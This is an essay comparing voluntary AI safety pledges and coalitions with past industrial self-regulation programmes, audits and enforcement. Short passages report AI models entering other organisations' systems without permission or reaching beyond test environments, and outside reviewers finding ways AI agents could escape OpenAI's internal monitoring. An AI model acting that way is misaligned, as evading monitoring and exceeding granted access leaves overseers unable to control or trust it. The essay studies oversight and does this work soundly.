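The summits resemble the broad but shallow treaties Barrett describes. The United States and China could both accept the New Delhi declaration because it required so little of either. That may not be a loss, since the thresholds promised at Seoul suggest that a stricter text might not have achieved much.

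### Shanghai and Manchester

China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would compete with these groups for members. It would be open to any state and focus on giving poorer countries access to AI. Guey and colleagues see it as an example of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which governments unhappy with existing institutions build new ones to contest their rules.

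As of June 2026, China's proposed AI organisation had little formal structure. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI bodies and agreements out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Chinese proposal scored one, the Hiroshima process three and the EU's AI Act five. Nobody had settled who would fund the organisation or make its decisions, so it has no record to assess. If it attracts members, other coalitions may compete by offering developing countries more benefits, but this competition would give them little reason to tighten their safety commitments.

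Britain's latest proposal is meant to combine wide membership with stricter content. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Independent checks would go well beyond the summit declarations. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and usually works by consensus, so the least willing member will have great influence over the wording. Burnham also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking others to agree to checks it doesn't yet require at home. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels is also looking toward a global AI deal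 now that the American midterm elections are over.

### Promises about a single harm

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. Seven more joined later. The signatories promised to assess their models for this risk, try to detect deceptive content on their services and respond to it appropriately.

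Within weeks, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators by asking each one 40 times for election disinformation, such as a picture of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed.

| Image generator | Had its company signed? | Attempts that produced a misleading image |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | Yes | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | Yes | 35% |
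| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | Yes | 28% |

The signatories did much better than the outsider, but their tools still produced a misleading image a third of the time. The test came so soon after the signing that the difference probably reflects what kinds of companies joined more than the accord's effect on them. OpenAI had already announced in January that its image generator would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. It later said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the US election.

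The 2024 elections went better than many people had feared. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton studied 78 political deepfakes from that year and found that about half weren't meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. If they are right, the accord deserves little credit, since demand for deceptive AI content was low anyway. The Brennan Center for Justice reviewed the companies' progress a year later and criticised the accord's lack of accountability.

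Sexual images made without consent are a harder case because the demand is high. In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would stress-test their models to guard against such images and, "when appropriate", remove nude images from training data. The White House set up no public check on whether the companies kept these promises.

The International AI Safety Report (2026) found that sexual deepfakes were increasingly common, and cited a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women. The apps' makers had not joined the 2024 pledge, and would have had to give up their business to keep it. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared there. xAI, which makes Grok, had not joined the pledge either.

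The coalition may have behaved well and still had little effect, because a few careless outsiders can supply everyone who wants the images. The EU has banned AI systems that generate them since December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security, and the ban applies even to companies that would never have made a voluntary commitment.

Progress on military AI has been measured only by signatures. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. About the same number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 signed the declaration there, and that the United States and China did not. The largest military powers left as the texts became more specific. Nordhaus's model predicts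 this when a club asks for more without penalising outsiders. None of the declarations provided for inspections, so they are not evidence of how armies behave.

### Did one coalition copy another?

The coalitions' texts closely resemble each other, and most include red-teaming, incident reports and marks on AI-generated content. This similarity does not show that competitors outside the coalitions copied them, because the same companies accepted similar wording each time. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the White House pledge, the Seoul pledge, the election accord and the EU code, and all reported under the Hiroshima framework.

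The organisers also borrow from each other deliberately, as the G20 did from the OECD and the G7 from the White House pledge. Bogen and colleagues explain that the designers of the Hiroshima framework wanted to spare global companies duplicate work, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* compares the framework's second version with the EU's rules for the same reason. A company that has already written one report can reuse most of it, which makes it easier to join another group but gives companies no reason to exceed that group's standards.

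Emulation would mean that one group adopted a costly measure after seeing another do so, to avoid falling behind. The best example is the creation of public institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a day of each other at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. These institutes need funding and specialist staff, so they go further than a shared text. But the copying was between countries, most of which already belonged to the same groups. The influence also didn't always favor safety. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and a few months later the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name too.

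The safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul pledge, are the closest a rival coalition has come to copying it. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more transparent, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment observed that their promises were converging with those of Western companies. They may have been responding to their own government, which backs the alliance that organised the Chinese commitments, but they would have known what companies had promised at Seoul. They left out the thresholds for intolerable risk and the commitment to pause, which are the parts of the Seoul pledge that could stop a product.

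## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

AI pledges are only about three years old, and most studies of them count what companies have published. Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them on toxic emissions, accidents or days spent breaking the law.

### Responsible Care without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes set no targets for how much.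 Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme using the emissions reports that American factories must file by law, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business that year.

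Members started out dirtier than similar firms and improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither method showed that members improved faster.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so the programme would have looked like a success from its members' figures alone. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) has the same problem. It reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, which means little unless we know what non-members did.

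Moral hazard, in which firms make less effort once membership protects them from criticism, explains the slow improvement better than adverse selection, in which programmes that don't check their members attract firms with bad records. Members did start out dirty, as adverse selection would predict, but firms that joined later were no dirtier than existing members, so polluters weren't rushing in.

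The reasons firms join can also distort comparisons between members and non-members. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, their slow progress may not be the programme's fault. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* predicts each plant's membership from the circumstances of its company's other plants. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership didn't reduce pollution per employee, and some estimates suggested that it increased toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%.

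The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

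Companies probably had more reason to prevent accidents than pollution, which mostly harms people outside the company. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident with an average number of injuries cost a chemical company about 1.4% of its market value, and a death cost another 2.6%.

Barnett and King also measured how much an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business. The average loss was about 0.3% before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Non-members benefited as much as members, so they could free ride on the programme's reputation. Barnett and King think openness and better emergency help may explain the change. But taken together with the pollution studies, their results suggest that a programme can restore investors' confidence in an industry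 without making its members cleaner. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000, which shows that a programme can spread widely without evidence that it works.

### What outside certification changed

Lenox called the research findings "a black eye for the chemical industry", and the programme's vice president said the programme was taking the criticism seriously, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the programme required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

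If a lack of checking had been the main problem, members should then have started to outperform outsiders. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

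The most likely explanation is that the auditors had no emissions target to enforce. They checked whether a company had a management system, with procedures, people responsible for them and a way to correct mistakes, so it could pass while polluting as much as before.

### ISO 14001 and time spent breaking the law

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996, also concerns management. A plant reviews its environmental practices, plans improvements and decides who is responsible for them. Most plants that adopt it hire an outside auditor to certify them, and the auditor returns every year. Setup and the first audit can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Plants with poor environmental records may adopt the standard, and it doesn't require them to pollute less.

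In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American plants subject to air pollution rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. But Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification itself reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

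The estimate is larger because Potoski and Prakash corrected for self-selection. Plants that had broken the rules about half the time were nearly twice as likely to seek certification as plants that always or never complied, so a plain comparison would understate the benefit. They estimated each plant's chance of joining from its past compliance, inspections, size and other characteristics, then adjusted the comparison. In their main model, they assumed that a plant's emissions affect whether it joins but don't otherwise affect its compliance, because American air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork. The result held when they dropped this assumption. Even so, most of the 25 days comes from a statistical correction based on only 151 certified plants.

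The benefit was somewhat smaller among plants that already had perfect records. Admitting plants with poor records therefore seems to have helped, because they had more to fix.

Later studies disagree about whether certification reduces pollution. Prakash and Potoski concluded in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) that certified plants pollute less on average. Philippe Barla's 2007 study of 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec found some reduction in one measure of water pollution, but no reduction in suspended solids or the volume of waste water.

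A management standard may work better for compliance because the law already specifies what a plant must do. Some plants break rules through ignorance or disorganisation, and a better system helps them notice violations. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker. Regulators also gave plants a reason to join, since those inspected more often were more likely to seek certification.

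The US government's 33/50 programme had a similar effect. More than 1,200 firms promised to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that firms joined because they expected lighter scrutiny from regulators, that they received it, and that pollution fell.

### Reactor operators as each other's hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced operators from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be. The teams report privately to the managers of the plant they inspect, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

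Each operator had good reason to worry about the others, because one bad failure could turn the public against every reactor. Barnett and King recount that the institute's founding chairman said "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Shares in electric utilities generally fell after the accident.

Insurance also links the owners of nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all the other reactor owners must share the excess cost. Jack Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, argues that this makes the plants one another's insurers and was the main reason for founding INPO. He probably overstates the importance of shared liability in 1979, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere. Today the limit is more than $150 million. Devanney also notes that a plant would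 find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO, so an operator can't leave just because an inspection is inconvenient.

The institute could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the commission had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If so, the commission's power to close a plant may have mattered more to INPO than the commission's everyday supervision.

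Reactors did become more reliable. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by 1990. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The government tightened its own rules after the accident, and since every operator joined at about the same time, there are no outsiders to compare with members.

In the oil industry, by contrast, the main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, also wrote safety standards. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cites an industry representative who told the commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The government then copied many of them into its regulations. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers were more than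 four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. European regulators had made companies show that they had a complete system for managing safety, a requirement the American Petroleum Institute had resisted for years.

The commission pointed to INPO as a model, but Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that oil companies would find it harder to copy. Collective action by oil executives raises more concerns under competition law than collective action by regulated utilities, and the companies would worry about revealing proprietary information.

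### Paris and its self-set pledges

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is the closest international equivalent of the Seoul pledge. Almost every country joined. Each chooses its own target, publishes it, and is expected to submit a more ambitious one every five years. Countries report their emissions and experts review the reports. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but can't punish it.

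Climate pledges became more ambitious. The EU first promised to cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and later raised the target to 55%. The United States promised a cut of 26% to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and then 50% to 52% by 2030.

Delivery has been weaker. In 2024, American emissions were only about 20% below 2005 levels. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new targets. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme calculated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries met their pledges in full, but by 2.8°C under their existing policies. Global emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024.

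The agreement may still have helped. When countries adopted it, their policies were expected to make global emissions in 2030 about 16% higher than in 2015. By 2023 the projected increase had fallen to 3%. But solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper, and because nearly every country joined, there is again no good comparison group.

Countries seem to have found it easier to raise their targets than to meet them, partly because a government has to do little when it announces a distant target. Anthropic's early promises about future models had a similar weakness.

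### Which conditions AI meets

The table compares how the programmes worked. It shows two versions of Responsible Care because outside certification changed the design.

| Programme | Outside check | Consequence of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Pollution no better than outsiders'; accidents probably fewer |
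| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory audit | Loss of certification | No detectable further effect |
| ISO 14001 | Annual audit by a certifier | Loss of certification; legal penalties if the plant breaks the law | Better compliance; mixed results on pollution |
| INPO | Inspections by experienced operators | Trouble getting insurance; referral to the regulator | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, cause uncertain |
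| Paris agreement | Expert review of reports | None | Stronger targets, weaker delivery |

Entry rules seem to matter less than what happens after a member joins. INPO took in every operator, and certification helped plants with poor records most. An AI coalition could therefore admit a careless developer, as long as it checked progress and withheld the badge until the developer improved. The Seoul pledge has no way to do that, and companies that never published a safety framework have kept whatever credit they got for signing.

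Outside audits seem to work best when the auditor has a clear standard to apply, and the 2026 White House accord doesn't settle what that standard will be. If auditors check only that a company has a process for managing risk, the experience of Responsible Care suggests that the audits may not make its models safer.

Finding a better standard is harder for AI than for chemicals, because nobody can weigh the risk from a model as they can weigh a chemical release. King and Lenox noted that their study depended on unusually detailed public reporting, and that nobody could have done the same research in many other industries. For AI, auditors could instead measure how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards, how quickly a company reports incidents, or whether it finished its tests before release. These measures would still miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

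The speed of AI development also makes annual audits less useful. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector can return to the same machine and see whether its operators fixed a problem. But an AI developer may have replaced its best model several times before an auditor returns. AI auditors would need ongoing access to a company's work, including models it uses only internally.

**Penalties** can be strong without being fines. INPO's members can't easily do without insurance, so insurance works like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club. An AI developer can train and sell a model without joining any safety body, so it would lose little except some reputation by leaving one. Insurers, cloud providers or large customers could change this by requiring membership. Competition law made it hard for chemical companies to punish one another, and AI companies would probably face the same difficulty,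 so an outside body would be better placed to impose penalties.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but it is unclear how strongly AI companies share one. The AI industry is small, like the nuclear industry, and a disaster could bring restrictions on everyone. But after a smaller incident, customers might switch to a rival. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they had little to gain from another's failure and little to lose by sharing what they had learned. Researchers could test this by applying Barnett and King's method to listed AI companies. If an incident at one company lowers its rivals' share prices, the companies have a financial reason to police one another, whereas a rise would give them a reason to stay quiet.

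The programmes with the best evidence of success operated under **a credible threat of law**. ISO 14001 helped plants obey rules that regulators already enforced, and INPO could ask a regulator to close a nuclear plant. In the oil industry, by contrast, the government relied on standards written by the industry's own lobbyists. The EU's AI Office can pose such a threat to AI companies, but the United States has no federal agency with comparable power over the companies that train most frontier models.

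## Whether a pledge can bind without law

Outside checks helped nuclear plants and certified factories most when a regulator backed the checks. The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 calls for outside checks but has no regulator to back them, so it is a good test of whether a pledge can bind by itself.

### What the six companies signed

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 White House pledge, did not sign.

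The text, which The Tribune quotes at length, has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

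The worry about hacking came from real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties, names no supervisory agency and sets up no certification, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a customer might know that a company has an auditor without knowing what the auditor found.

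The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. On December 3 they met the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

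The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date before an auditor had examined a single model. No deadline had passed by early December, and nobody can yet say whether the signatories have kept it. The rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit suggests that most will meet the dates, but what happens in the following year will matter more.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in October that officials would do some checking of their own rather than simply wait for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce existing liability laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the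 task force's own report on AI is due 120 days after Trump announced the group on October 4, which would be about February 1.

### Who should judge the risk

The libertarian Cato Institute makes the best case for the accord. A company can change its controls as models change, without waiting for a legislature, and can choose an auditor who understands the technology, with or without a government license. The auditor may find a flaw before anybody is hurt, and if something does go wrong, a court can use the audit record to tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the government can punish companies that break public promises.

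Cato admits that the accord has some large gaps. A new developer that never signed would not be bound by it unless courts came to treat it as the industry's normal standard of care. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may govern them. Nobody has defined "robust" controls or said whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. Cato also fears that officials have too much freedom, since they could use other powers to punish a company, as when they used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

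Critics start from the companies' incentives. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers have to make decisions in the public interest. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's work on AI ethics, also objects to companies judging their own risks. Even an honest company tends to neglect losses that fall on others, as in free riding.

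Cato treats the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, but it is probably the accord's weakest point. A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

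Gujarat had a legal limit and a regulator who read the reports, so the factories had a reason to care what auditors wrote. But the six signatories could copy Gujarat's central fund and random assignment of auditors without a new law. The four layers contain nothing that prohibits or calls for either measure.

### When a broken promise is illegal

Cato looks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for enforcement. The law that created the FTC bans deceptive practices in commerce. The agency considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions, such as what to buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

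A case usually begins with a demand for documents. If the agency thinks it can prove deception, it files a complaint, and most companies settle by accepting an order that may last 20 years. Companies often pay no fine for a first offence, but they are fined if they break the order.

Google's experience shows that a regulator can enforce a voluntary promise. In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built on Gmail, and the FTC charged that it had used people's data in ways that broke its own privacy policy. The FTC also charged that Google had deceived people by claiming to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary framework for handling Europeans' data. Google settled in 2011, accepting an order but no fine. A year later it paid $22.5 million over charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

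A similar case against a signatory of the accord would depend on the wording. Whether a company hired an outside auditor by December 31 is a matter of fact, and so is whether it tested a particular model for cyberattack skills before release, as its published statement said. But whether something is "robust" is a matter of opinion, and a company that promised to "aim" to hold a meeting by a certain date can miss the date without having said anything false.

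A promise about the future is also hard to challenge as deceptive, because a company may sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, so a deception charge would be hard to sustain. A developer that quietly skipped the tests described in its framework would be much more vulnerable to such a charge.

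The statement also has to matter to customers, but a promise to guard against biological weapons mostly protects other people. Securities law offers another route to enforcement against a listed company such as Anthropic, because investors may care about risks that customers ignore.

Someone must also be willing to bring the case. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC's statute, though states have similar laws. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump named FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. He may know the promises better than anybody, but his colleagues on the task force also have a stake in the accord looking successful.

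Stronger enforcement might also make pledges worse. If only precise promises can get a company into trouble, its lawyers will advise it to make vague ones. Companies kept writing voluntary privacy policies after the Google case, but they could hardly do business online without one, whereas no company has to publish a pause commitment.

### The Han model

Enforcing a pledge in this way can punish only the developers who made it, because a developer that never promised to be careful can't be accused of deceiving anyone. Despite this gap, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that, under some conditions, punishing only those who break a pledge works better than punishing every risk-taker.

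Their model begins with two teams racing to build a dominant AI product. In each round a team is either careful, which costs 1, or careless, which costs nothing and lets it work 1.5 times as fast. The teams share a small income of 4 in each round according to their speed, and the first to finish about 100 rounds of work wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. But a careless team may cause a disaster and lose everything.

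The payoffs below, in average winnings per round, follow from these numbers.

| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Both careful | Both careless | One careless, one careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 each | 62 each | 122 for the careless team, 0.6 for the careful one |
| 50% | 51 each | 39 each | 76 for the careless team, 0.6 for the careful one |
| 90% | 51 each | 8 each | 15 for the careless team, 0.6 for the careful one |

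At a 20% risk, both teams do better if both take the risk. Han and colleagues call this useful innovation and think nobody should punish it. At 50%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, which holds for risks from about 33% to about 78%. At 90%, they are in an assurance game, and teams in the model usually end up being careful without any help.

Han and colleagues then add a pledge. Before the race, each team may offer to be careful, and a pact exists only if both do. A team that breaks the pact can be slowed down as a punishment, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. Teams can follow five strategies:

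- pledge, be careful with a partner that also pledged, and punish cheating
- pledge and be careful with such a partner, but leave the punishing to others
- pledge and then cheat
- refuse to pledge and be careless
- refuse to pledge and be careful anyway

The first two kinds of team are careless when their partner refuses to pledge. In a population of 100 teams, those that do badly tend to copy those that do well, and occasionally a team tries something new. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

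When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse to pledge take over, and nobody punishes them. In the lower part of the dilemma range, teams that pledge and punish take over. When the risk is higher still, most teams are careful without a pledge. In all three cases, the result is close to the best outcome for the teams as a group.

When risk is low, punishing every risk-taker leaves teams worse off, because it pushes them to be careful and earn 51 when they could have earned 62. A regulator could avoid this by punishing carelessness only in dangerous races, but it would need to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it often doesn't. With a pledge, the regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because teams choose for themselves whether to commit.

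At medium risk, pledges work because a team that refuses to pledge can no longer exploit a careful partner. If the risk is 50%, for example, a careless team that meets a careful one gets 76 without pledges. With pledges, a team that refuses gets only 39 because its partner is careless too, while two teams that pledge and keep their word get 51 each. Refusing therefore leaves a team worse off, even though no one punishes it.

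Teams that pledge and then cheat still need to be punished. In one version of the model, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. If punishing instead brings the punisher to a stop, some cheats survive. Punishment by an institution gives similar results without slowing the cheat's partner.

The crucial assumption is about who gets hurt. In the model a disaster costs only the careless team its winnings, so "best for everyone" means best for the teams. In the time that two careful teams win one prize, two careless teams working at speed *s* win *s*(1 − *r*) prizes on average, where *r* is the chance of disaster. Leaving aside the small sums in each round, carelessness is better for them when *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% at a speed of 1.5. If each disaster also cost outsiders *h* prizes, carelessness would be better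 for society only when

*r* < (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

If *h* were 9, the limit would fall from 33% to 3.3%. Letting companies refuse, as the model does, makes sense when an accident would ruin one company's product. But if an AI system could help someone start an epidemic, a company that refuses endangers people who had no part in the race, and the case for leaving it alone mostly disappears.

The model also requires that teams can see whether their partner was careful in the previous round and can slow it down. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could meet these requirements. The model deals with pairs, but among ten developers, a pledge that lapsed whenever anyone refused would let one careless company release the other nine from their promises. Clauses in existing safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do already have some of this effect.

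### Letting evaluators in

The accord has nothing like the punishment in the model, but some developers have begun to provide the observation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that under Amodei's September 2026 offer, outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished product. He thought companies would agree on common standards more easily if evaluators could verify them.

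Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish when negotiating terms, because they feared leaking trade secrets. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which started at the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

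METR had reviewed both companies earlier in the year, under looser arrangements.

| | OpenAI, July to August | Anthropic's research speed, August to October | Anthropic's embedded evaluators, since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood Research | METR | Six METR employees |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some staff | Internal data and staff interviews | Systems, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
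| What the public sees | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's reports, with redactions | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
| Can evaluators object to redactions publicly? | No | METR said that they limited its estimates | Yes, without revealing what is hidden |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found ways AI agents could have escaped OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. At Anthropic, METR estimated that models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research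 group says*.

These reviews are the best evidence so far that AI pledges can be verified. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish. METR compared Anthropic's published account of its risks with internal data, found that the account fell short, and said so publicly. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had issued a risk report would have passed the company.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would give other developers a road map. This is a fair point about safety as well as trade secrets, because the explanation would help everyone go faster. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR on the most important question.

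METR accepts donations but is not paid by the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Each company still chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them. Embedded evaluators could help rivals notice cheating within days instead of months, provided the evaluators can tell someone outside the company who then acts.

### A standards body

The US government also looks at models before release, under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of June 2. The framework's rules aren't public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

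Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more open arrangement in July. He wanted a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of its money, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* explains that once the tests were shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling in the United States. The body would update its tests every quarter, keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and might coordinate a slowdown.

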